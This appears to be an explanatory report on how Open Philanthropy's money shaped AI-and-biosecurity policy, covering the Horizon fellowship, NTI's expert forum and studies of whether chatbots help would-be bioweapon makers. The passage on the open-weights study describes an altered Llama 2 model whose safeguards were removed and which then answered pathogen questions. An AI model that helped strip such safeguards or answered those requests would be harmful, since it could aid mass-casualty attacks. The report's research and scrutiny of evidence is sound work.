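Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. The standard salary is now $130,000, with at least $190,000 for senior fellows and $78,000 for junior ones, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Offices get a specialist without paying that salary, so demand is strong. When Open Philanthropy planned the programme, it noted that a similar fellowship, TechCongress, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. With such demand, the people who choose the fellows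 have more influence than the competing offices over which kinds of expertise reach Congress.

News reports cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Congress wrote the act mainly to let agencies exchange staff with states, universities and nonprofits. The House and Senate also have their own ethics rules for outside fellows.

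The first grant, in January 2022, was for $2,869,940, and Open Philanthropy listed it under both AI and biosecurity. It paid for the 2022 fellows, some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Press accounts call it Horizon's start-up money, but the launch grants to Horizon were separate and came later.

The largest known contribution to Horizon is $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, puts all grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024 at $30.1 million, so Good Ventures supplied about 39%. Adding $100,000 from Open Philanthropy's action fund and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which Open Philanthropy often sent its grants, raises the share to 61%. The years are approximate. Horizon received $3.9 million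 in contributions in 2023 according to Cause IQ, another compiler of nonprofit data, so it must have recorded most of the Good Ventures money in a different year.

Horizon's 2024 donors are hard to identify because about 95% of that year's listed money came through donor-advised funds at National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, and the people behind it do not appear in the filings. Politico asked Zwetsloot what portion of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's other supporters, but the foundation's two gifts total $25,000, less than 0.1% of the $30.1 million.

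### Whom the fellowship selected

*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the original advertisement from 2021, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" among the main criteria, along with aptitude for policy work and some relevant expertise. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the distant future is a major moral priority. The application form, which the organizers posted online as Technology Policy Fellowship, also included a question about how the applicant's plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

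The wording was softer in a document that Open Philanthropy updated in August 2022. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also praised "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's website no longer had the language about shared interests when Politico looked in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

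These statements may all have been accurate when they were made. Someone can also be interested in catastrophic risks and think that others exaggerate them. But the 2021 criterion is harder to read as open to such a person, because it included alignment with priorities as well as interests. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing the first fellows. Even if the consultants did all the screening, they were using criteria that favoured people who agreed with the funder.

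Open Philanthropy published biographies of the first 15 fellows, who were more varied than the criteria suggest. Ten specialized in AI and five in biosecurity. One of the AI fellows joined a project on equity in civic technology. Another had organized for Data for Black Lives, which later helped hold a briefing in Congress on the threats that existing AI systems pose to civil rights. Critics accuse the funder's network of drawing attention away from such threats.

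The biosecurity fellows had closer ties to Open Philanthropy's existing grantees. Two went to the Johns Hopkins centre, one to NTI, one to the Pentagon and one to the health department. The Pentagon fellow, Jess Rogers, had once worked for NTI. Jassi Pannu, one of the two at Johns Hopkins, was also in the centre's leadership programme, held a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks and had consulted for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, all of which Open Philanthropy funded.

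Pannu had previously worked at Google AI, and an early AI fellow came to the Senate from NVIDIA, the chip company. The fellowship's organizers also expected moves in the other direction, and wrote in the 2021 advertisement that some fellows would probably go on to AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organizations. They recommended changing employers every few years to "cross-pollinate ideas", and added that continuing social ties would matter. The organizers openly hoped to create the kind of network that critics describe, in which people know one another and work in different institutions.

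### The dispute over fellows in Congress

In October 2023, when Congress was considering how to regulate AI, Politico reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI for the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the co-author of an AI licensing proposal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives.

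The article established that the fellows worked in Senate offices, but not what effect they had on policy. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and mostly helped with the senator's work on a biotechnology commission. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on licensing, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow. An aide who understands a technical subject better than the supervisor can still influence a bill, for instance by choosing which experts the office calls.

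*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also argued that they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects from which their backers could gain, and called such work "a conflict of interest." Open Philanthropy's own description of the fellowship listed drafting legislation and educating lawmakers among fellows' duties in Congress.

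The broader half of Stretton's rule would ban fellows from working in any area where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had pointed out in 2021 that such programmes are common in Washington, citing one in which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health funder, pays for health policy fellows. The ban would probably end that programme too. Stretton's narrower point about financial gain fits this case better, because Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic in 2023. Stretton also described the fellows as the AI industry's own staffers. One had come straight from OpenAI, but a foundation was paying the salaries.

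Zwetsloot and Levine both compared Horizon with TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The programmes work in mostly the same way. But when asked in 2021 how the new programme would differ, its organizers said in *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that one difference was in selection, because they particularly wanted fellows who shared the funder's focus on AI and biosecurity.

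Horizon also says it will refuse money from any donor who seems to want specific policy outcomes. This policy would stop a company from paying for a fellow to help pass a particular bill, but it would not exclude a donor like Open Philanthropy, whose stated aim was to bring people who care about certain dangers into government, whatever they then recommended.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names and hosts and the size of the grant, but a lawmaker or lobbyist who met one of the fellows would have had to look this up. The money that has reached Horizon through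 donor-advised funds is harder to trace.

The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the first Trump administration who later became Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member. Horizon is evidently not partisan, but the main criticism is that it promotes concern about catastrophic risks, and people in either party can share that concern.

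Only one placement in these accounts explicitly combined AI and biology. A data scientist employed by a grantee went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that restricts exports of sensitive technology. The fellow studied what Horizon's profile called "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks", and later received an offer to stay in government. The profile does not say what the fellow concluded or whether officials used the work.

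A fellow's placement in a congressional office does not prove that the fellow influenced its legislation. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had helped. Many people who worry about China want export controls on chips and have no connection to effective altruism, so Banks could well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

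Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. Some of Open Philanthropy's critics agreed that its network had grown because so few staff in Washington understood technology. If Congress paid for more of its own specialists, it would depend less on the funder's choice of fellows.

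### Careers and judgment in a small field

Shared employers are weaker evidence of a funder's influence when that funder supports most of the employers in the field. An estimate commissioned by Open Philanthropy suggested that effective altruist donors supply over 80% of philanthropic money for work on the worst biological disasters. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that these donors also support 80% of the jobs. An expert who takes three of these jobs at random would have a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of never working for a grantee. More than 99% of such experts would therefore have a link to the donors, even if the money had never changed anyone's mind.

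An expert who expects to apply for another job in the field may hesitate to publish an attack on the funder that supports most of the likely employers. This can happen without any threat, and the expert's biography will not show it.

Matheny had written about the value of preventing human extinction long before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so the grant cannot have given him that concern. Yassif had worked on issues related to weapons of mass destruction for years before she joined the funder. In both cases, Open Philanthropy selected someone whose interests were already close to its own, then gave that person much more money and reach. Selecting people this way can still change which experts officials hear from.

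The fellowship allows a better test of influence than any of these careers. In 2021 every applicant had to write up to 500 words on one policy the US government should adopt on AI, biosecurity or a related technology. With the applicants' permission, researchers could compare those essays with what the same people wrote a few years later, both for the fellows and for applicants who narrowly missed selection. If the fellows had moved closer to the funder's views and the others had not, the fellowship probably influenced them. If both groups' views had changed in the same way, events in AI would be a more likely explanation.

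Some people in the effective altruism movement reached similar positions without Open Philanthropy's money. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend alone was paying for a new advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard. A search for shared donors would have missed the advocacy group at that point, though he came from the same movement as many of Open Philanthropy's staff.

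## Meetings and expert forums that joined the two fields

People can come to share a view of a danger by meeting to discuss it, even if they never change jobs. The best-documented series of these meetings began in 2023, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) interviewed more than 30 experts on AI and biology for a report. The report recommended an international forum, and NTI convened one the following year. The forum has since produced a joint statement and two surveys of new technology.

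### The 2023 report and its doubters

After the interviews for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), Carter, Wheeler and colleagues discussed their preliminary findings with the interviewees and some additional experts at an online workshop in August. They wrote that they had not sought a consensus from the group and that the recommendations were theirs alone.

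One of the five authors, Jaime Yassif, had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. The authors thanked Fidelity Charitable for supporting the work. Fidelity Charitable manages donor-advised funds for many people, so the acknowledgment does not show whose money it was.

An appendix names 27 workshop participants, at least seven of whom had a link to Open Philanthropy's grants. Jason Matheny and Sella Nevo worked at RAND, and three others worked at Johns Hopkins, the Council on Strategic Risks and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had paid for Jonas Sandbrink's doctoral research. Kevin Esvelt's employer, the MIT Media Lab, received $264,000 in March 2025, long after the workshop, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. Many of the other 20 were laboratory scientists or worked for biotechnology companies, so they had reasons to know the subject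 independent of policy grants.

The report includes a chart, adapted from Sandbrink's paper and credited to it, that illustrates the distinction between chatbots and design tools. An idea from research that Open Philanthropy funded therefore reached a report by one of its grantees, though the chart may have been included simply because it was useful.

Carter and colleagues reported in their executive summary that the experts disagreed about the level of risk. Nearly all thought someone could use a chatbot to learn how to do harm with a pathogen or toxin. They were divided on how much this mattered, since some believed chatbots added very little to an internet search. They also disagreed about how much laboratory know-how a chatbot could provide and how much an attacker would need.

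Experts also had doubts about design tools. Some considered them more likely than chatbots to produce something worse than nature had, but a few thought they might not help much with anything as complex as a pathogen. People who knew the tools said a protein design tool counts as successful if 20% to 50% of its designs meet their criteria, so users still have to make and test many designs that fail. A few experts also pointed out that compulsory safeguards could serve the commercial interests of the largest AI developers, as critics of licensing were arguing at the time.

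NTI released the report in London during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, on the day President Biden issued an executive order on AI. NTI's announcement, *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards to Prevent Misuse*, described the dangers and listed six recommendations. It did not mention that the experts disagreed about the risk, or that some doubted chatbots made much difference.

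The report reached governments eight months later, when the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on disease threats, cited it in the *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

### Building the forum

More than 25 people attended the forum's first meeting, which NTI held online in April 2024. They included representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. The participants supported the idea of a forum, noting that no global body existed for the subject. NTI reports that it brought a draft research agenda and a white paper on the forum's structure to a meeting of experts in Cambridge, England, that June. The experts worked on both and suggested pilot projects to make design tools safer.

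NTI's white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, gave the forum the goal of developing a "shared vision of emerging risks and benefits". ("AIxBio" is the field's shorthand for AI combined with biology.) NTI compared seven organizations that the forum might imitate, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency that sets safety rules for air travel. NTI admired the agency's credibility but noted that it takes about two years to agree on a standard, which was probably too slow for AI.

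NTI preferred to start with something closer to the World Economic Forum or the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI had created to improve the screening of DNA orders. NTI wanted the new forum to become independent within two or three years, publish its finances and resist undue influence from any single organization or government. NTI was still publishing the forum's work in 2026. Claire Qureshi, the chief executive of the allied donor Sentinel Bio, is a member of the forum.

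Two working groups do the detailed work, one on biological design tools and the other on new capabilities, risk assessment and model testing. In the white paper, NTI had proposed that the second group's subjects include a "shared understanding of the threat model", so agreement about the danger was one of the forum's aims from the start. NTI later set up another group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, to improve the biological tests that developers and evaluators run on AI models. SecureBio, another Open Philanthropy grantee, gives that group technical advice.

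### Coding the members

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names only 19 of the forum's more than 25 members, those who wished to highlight their participation. A simple way to code these 19 is to count a member if public records show that the member's employer has ever received money from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or an allied donor, for any purpose.

| Employer's link to the donors | Members | Employers |
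|---|---:|---|
| Recorded grant or gift | 1 | RAND |
| Is itself an allied donor | 1 | Sentinel Bio |
| Looser tie | 2 | CEPI, IBBIS |
| No confirmed grant | 1 | National University of Singapore |
| Not coded | 12 | Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and nine others |
| No employer listed | 2 | None |

Under the strict rule, the count is one in 19. It rises to two if we include the donor's own chief executive, and to four if we accept looser ties. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, announced a partnership with Sentinel Bio in September 2025, but Tessa and Anemone (2025) mention no payment in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* recommends that donors give IBBIS unrestricted money, but this does not show that a grant was made.

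These counts are minimums because twelve employers are uncoded and may be funded, and at least seven members are unnamed. The true share could be far higher than four in 19.

Some of the uncoded employers clearly have other sources of money. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's richest companies, and Twist Bioscience sells synthetic DNA. Oyewale Tomori works at a genomics centre at Redeemer's University in Nigeria. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Sentinel Awarded $100 Million to Prevent Pandemics*, a project co-led from that university won $100 million from the foundation. (The project, called Sentinel, is separate from Sentinel Bio.)

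Coding by employer also misses personal connections. Piers Millett, who represents IBBIS, wrote the 2017 article on existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now leads the funder's biosecurity team. Four of the 19 members had also worked on the 2023 report that proposed the forum, Nicole Wheeler as an author and three others as participants. That overlap is probably better evidence of a close-knit group than the grant count, because it shows people endorsing an idea they had helped develop.

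### The joint statement

In July 2025 the forum issued a statement that now has 43 listed signatories. According to NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, AI is likely to lower the barriers to causing harm with biology and could "raise the ceiling" on possible harm. Sandbrink, who signed the statement, had distinguished between these two claims in 2023. The statement added newer worries, including AI agents that carry out research with little supervision and designs that evade vaccines or disease surveillance. In its most damaging scenario, a sophisticated attacker releases an engineered biological agent that does at least as much damage as COVID-19.

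The signatories thought that without sufficient safeguards, AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could be feasible "within the next few years". They conceded that building an engineered virus is "not trivial" but did not revisit the dispute about tacit knowledge that had divided the experts in 2023.

A signed statement attracts people who agree with it, so this one would probably have sounded more united than the interviews even if nobody had changed their mind. NTI could make the signatures more informative by publishing how many people it asked and how many declined. The technology had also changed. In 2023, experts were unsure whether design tools would ever produce reliable designs as complex as a pathogen. By early 2026, researchers had used an AI model called Evo to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked (Teran, 2026, *AIxBio Horizon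 Scan Winter 2025-2026*). That is only about 5%, and the virus is harmless to people, but the result gave experts good reason to worry more.

At least six signatories worked for organizations with recorded grants from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures: two at NTI and one each at Johns Hopkins, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the MIT Media Lab and Brown University's Pandemic Center. The true number is probably higher. But the list also includes Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; George Church, a Harvard geneticist; and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of them seems likely to need the funder's approval.

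Thirteen of the 19 named forum members signed the appeal, which is the forum's best-known product. The members from RAND and Google DeepMind did not, perhaps because their employers discourage staff from signing public appeals. One of them was the only forum member who met the strict funding rule.

The statement called for safeguards and governance in general terms. NTI added its own specific requests in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, such as public and private investment in safeguards for biological AI tools. The signatories had endorsed a description of the danger, so their signatures do not show support for NTI's requests. NTI then took the statement to Geneva, where it planned an event for diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention, according to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025).

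### Where experts still disagreed in 2026

Teran drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts for the forum's first survey, published in March 2026, which included a section on their disagreements. Some found AI models of whole genomes revolutionary, while others were underwhelmed. Some believed biologists already had enough data and needed only a cleverer model, but others thought the data was too messy for large advances. They also disagreed about whether AI companies would keep up their voluntary safeguards.

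None of the listed disagreements was about whether a chatbot would help a novice, the question that had split the experts in 2023. Teran instead reported that several leading AI companies had concluded that their models might provide such help if safeguards were removed. The field may have stopped debating the point, but Teran had set out to forecast technology, and interviews about trends in design tools would not reveal much about the skills of terrorists.

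### Asking research funders to sign

NTI has also tried to set standards for donors. In 2024 it launched the Bio Funders Compact with CEPI at a conference in Sydney. Signatories promise to review the safety and security of biological research before funding it and to check afterwards that the researchers followed good practice. They must also put someone in charge of these reviews and share their methods with other funders.

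NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists three signatories: CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. They do not include Coefficient Giving or the field's two largest philanthropic donors, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. Some of the money behind the effort came from the Canadian government, which supported CEPI's new biosecurity programme, according to the same document. NTI evidently gathered dozens of signatures for a statement about AI, but it has found few funders willing to accept new duties.

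NTI based the compact on the idea that funders have "significant leverage" over scientists at the start of a project. If NTI is right about laboratories, a funder could plausibly also influence which policy questions researchers study, although most general support lacks the compact's explicit conditions.

### Johns Hopkins and smaller meetings

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought experts together to discuss engineered pandemics before AI became part of the subject, in exercises such as Clade X in 2018. Its staff later joined NTI's process. Michael Montague took part in the 2023 report, and the center's director, Tom Inglesby, signed the 2025 statement.

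The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added to the two fields' shared vocabulary by defining the AI harms that governments should address first. At a minimum, it included help with making new pathogens, or viruses that now exist only in laboratories, if they could start pandemics in people or comparable outbreaks in animals or plants. The definition gives priority to very large disasters, as Open Philanthropy has done since 2014, and would exclude a poisoning that killed a hundred people.

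Johns Hopkins nevertheless made more cautious claims about current risks than many warnings did. In an April 2025 policy brief, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wrote that "the present risks of AIxBio are low", though it expected them to grow. Inglesby signed the forum's statement three months later. The two positions are compatible because the statement was mainly about future models. The brief is some evidence against the view that the funder's largest biosecurity grantees must exaggerate the threat to keep their funding.

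Some smaller gatherings with a known funder have no published results. Open Philanthropy listed $400,000 for Rutgers University to hold global discussions on the governance of the life sciences, and $7,500 for a biosecurity networking event run by Effective Altruism UK. A networking event may affect a small field as much as a formal meeting does, but it leaves outsiders little to examine.

The defence think tank CNAS and its partner INHR held a three-way dialogue that produced recommendations on AI and biotechnology. They noted that working group members took part as individuals and that the recommendations did not necessarily reflect everyone's views. Other events had a wider mix of backers. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a forum held alongside the Munich Security Conference whose partners included NTI, Sentinel Bio, the Gates Foundation, General Motors and Microsoft.

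### Manufactured agreement or ordinary standard-setting

A critic could argue that NTI created the agreement it now cites. NTI chose the experts, proposed the forum, wrote the papers that members discussed and published the statement. It also says the forum's structure gives its statements "the full weight of international consideration", although NTI decides whom to invite and no government has to approve the text.

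Defenders can reply that new technical fields usually begin this way, since somebody has to call the first meeting and experts get more done with a draft in front of them. Some of NTI's projects would also be useful to people who doubt the larger threat. For example, NTI worked with the company Lattice Automation on a standard way to attach a record of a DNA design's origins to its sequence, so that a company screening an order can see how the customer produced the design.

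NTI's forum differs from aviation standard-setting in two ways. Governments that negotiate air safety rules can count crashes, while the forum is trying to agree on the size of a danger that nobody has yet observed. All 193 member countries also have a right to attend the aviation agency's assembly, but a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no right to a seat at the forum. The forum is therefore better placed to settle how to screen DNA or test an AI model than to show that the threat is large.

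Scientists who design proteins with AI made a related appeal in an open letter. They too warned of toxins and bioweapons. They promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, whereas NTI wanted governments to require screening by law. The Decoder reported that the 131 signatories included the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. LeCun has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, so concern about misuse and support for screening were not confined to people who fear that outcome.

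## How funded studies became evidence for policy papers

In late 2023 a pseudonymous blogger who favoured openly released models looked for evidence, beyond lists of signatures, that could justify government restrictions on AI models, and published the results in an essay called "Propaganda or Science". The blogger alleged that Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the research linking chatbots to bioweapons, and that almost none of this research could have shown whether the link was real.

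The critic started from one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), in which Seger, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether companies should keep publishing the weights of their AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and alter it. The 22 authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that some highly capable models likely to appear soon might be too risky to publish, at least at first. One of their main worries was that such models could help people make biological weapons.

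The critic checked each source the paper cited on biological risk with two questions in mind. The first was whether a chatbot provides anything that a person could not easily get from a search engine, a textbook or a video. The second was whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. On this point the critic used the example of nuclear weapons, where the hard part is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

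In the critic's view, none of the sources passed. The best was a statement by Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. Anthropic said that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than they could with the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today" and might become serious within two or three years. It did not publish the data or method behind this judgment. Most of the other sources could be traced to a single experiment with no control group.

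The critic then traced the funding and found that Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to GovAI, about $1.4 million to SecureBio, and $500,000 to Helena, a think tank whose statement on AI and biosecurity the policy paper also cited. The critic offered two explanations. The funder may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and paid for studies that, through an oversight, could not answer the question. Or it may have "got what they paid for", meaning science just good enough to cite in a footnote. The critic acknowledged that the truth might lie between the two.

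### From a policy sentence to a classroom

One danger that Seger and colleagues listed was that future models might be capable of "making it easier for non-experts to access known biological weapons". They cited the 2023 paper in which Jonas Sandbrink distinguished chatbots from biological design tools.

Sandbrink argued, partly from history, that language models "may lower the barriers to biological misuse". Sandbrink had not run an experiment, and cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as evidence of what chatbots could do.

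*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described that exercise. Students and instructors without scientific training split into three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one shared computer to ask several chatbots for help planning a pandemic. The data were the groups' reports, at the end, of what they had learned. No group did the same task with only a search engine.

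The evidence at the end of this chain is an exercise in which about a dozen people worked for an hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledged this in their methods section, where they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. They were much less cautious in the abstract, where they wrote that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

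Seger and colleagues also cited the exercise directly, alongside Sandbrink, when they concluded that models able to assist weapons development might be too dangerous to publish. Both footnotes were based on the same experiment, though a reader would reasonably have counted them as two pieces of evidence.

The policy paper used "could", which is weaker than the "will" in the MIT abstract, but it did not mention the reason for doubt. Sandbrink called the risks speculative and objected that the exercise had no comparison group. The latest version of Sandbrink's paper dates from December 2023, so the objection may be newer than the citation. A legislator who read only the policy paper would not have learned that nobody had compared the chatbots with a search engine.

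Open Philanthropy was connected to all three papers in different ways. It supported GovAI as an institution and paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. Soice and colleagues named no funder; their connection is through two of the five authors, who also worked at SecureBio. A one-hour class costs very little, so theirs would probably have taken place without a grant. Sandbrink had also thanked Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the policy paper, for comments.

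### The open-weights study

The critic added one more paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), which came out while the essay was in progress. The paper named Open Philanthropy as its funder. Seven of its nine authors were at SecureBio, and two of them had also worked on the classroom exercise.

The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours posing as terrorists who wanted a pandemic virus and questioning two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. The version with Meta's safeguards usually refused to answer, while the other, which had been altered to answer anything, usually complied. No participant obtained everything on the researchers' checklist, though one came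 close.

Unlike the class, this study included a comparison, but only between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. It showed that people can strip the safeguards from a published model, which is relevant to policy. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study could not show whether chatbots help more than a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that publishing the weights of future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. They also cited Seger and colleagues, whose case rested partly on the earlier classroom exercise, but only for the point that nobody can stop third parties from removing safeguards. The new study supported that point on its own.

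### What the authors and other critics replied

One of the study's authors answered the essay at length and accepted its main criticism. The author wrote that a group using a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had discussed having one but decided against it. The author agreed that without such a group, the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. A second author said separately that the team had failed to make clear that it was worried about future models, and that it would revise the paper.

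The first author still thought the critic had missed why people use chatbots. They work more like a cheap tutor than a library, because they can explain an experiment and help when it goes wrong. The author asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models would do nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different. The author also noticed that the critic had counted future cancer cures among the benefits of open models without making a similar forecast about weapons.

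The critic's essay had already argued that if the claim was about future models, the experiment added nothing to it. If search engines had been invented only in 2020, a similar study could have shown volunteers using one to find alarming facts, and few people would have wanted to ban search engines as a result. The experiment's author agreed that the criticism was reasonable, but thought the experiment made the point clearer to policymakers. The critic replied by doubting that restricting open models would help, because most of the laboratory questions a terrorist would need to ask are innocent in themselves, and a closed chatbot would answer them.

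Others defended the policy paper. They pointed out that it did not propose banning any existing model, and that Seger and colleagues said in a footnote that they were not predicting how risky the next generation would be. But Seger and colleagues also wrote that it was "prudent to assume" the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and they wanted governments to start preparing. The critic reasonably objected that they made cautious claims about the facts and urgent ones about policy. One can defend that combination as insurance against an uncertain danger, but that is an argument from precaution, and the cited experiments add little support to it.

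A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, said that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of their case. The employee admitted that this makes mistakes hard to catch, since a researcher can misread a secret example and nobody else can check it. The critic answered that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret information should be beyond reproach in the reasoning they do show, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them.

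The criticism about funding drew the most concrete rebuttals. One commenter pointed to research that the critic had not mentioned. It was funded by Open Philanthropy and argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to models would do little to reduce that risk. Another noted that the critic's source for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. A third, who had spent a year and a half at a funded research organization, could recall only one project that the funder had requested. These are individual recollections and examples, but a funder that only wanted alarming findings would have had no reason to fund research that played down the risk.

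### RAND's randomized comparison

Several people in the debate were waiting for a RAND study that would include the missing control group. RAND published the result in January 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams of several types to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. There was no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability.

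The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw about 64% of the time. That is no evidence of an effect, but with only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If RAND had split the teams as evenly as possible and compared their average scores, AI would have had to raise scores by about one and a half standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With an increase that large, the typical team with AI would have beaten about 93% of the teams without it.

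Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts to RAND may have helped pay for the study, which produced the best-known early result against the claim that chatbots were already useful to attackers. Because the models dated from the summer of 2023, the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

RAND's teams only wrote plans, while the research group Active Site had beginners work in a laboratory. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

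Both groups could search the internet, and the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

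The trial had less statistical power than intended because so few participants succeeded. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, and participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory.

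Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. They greatly overestimated the benefit of AI and underestimated how hard the work would be. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Hong and colleagues received grants from the allied donor Sentinel Bio, the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. SecureBio and RAND staff also helped, and one author of the open-weights study sat on the committee that judged whether participants had completed enough of the trial. Sceptics now cite the result, even though the people whom the 2023 critic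 suspected of creating alarm helped produce it.

Even so, the trial tested only whether AI improved performance, not whether AI worsened it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that researchers may not find.

### Beginners on written and coding tasks

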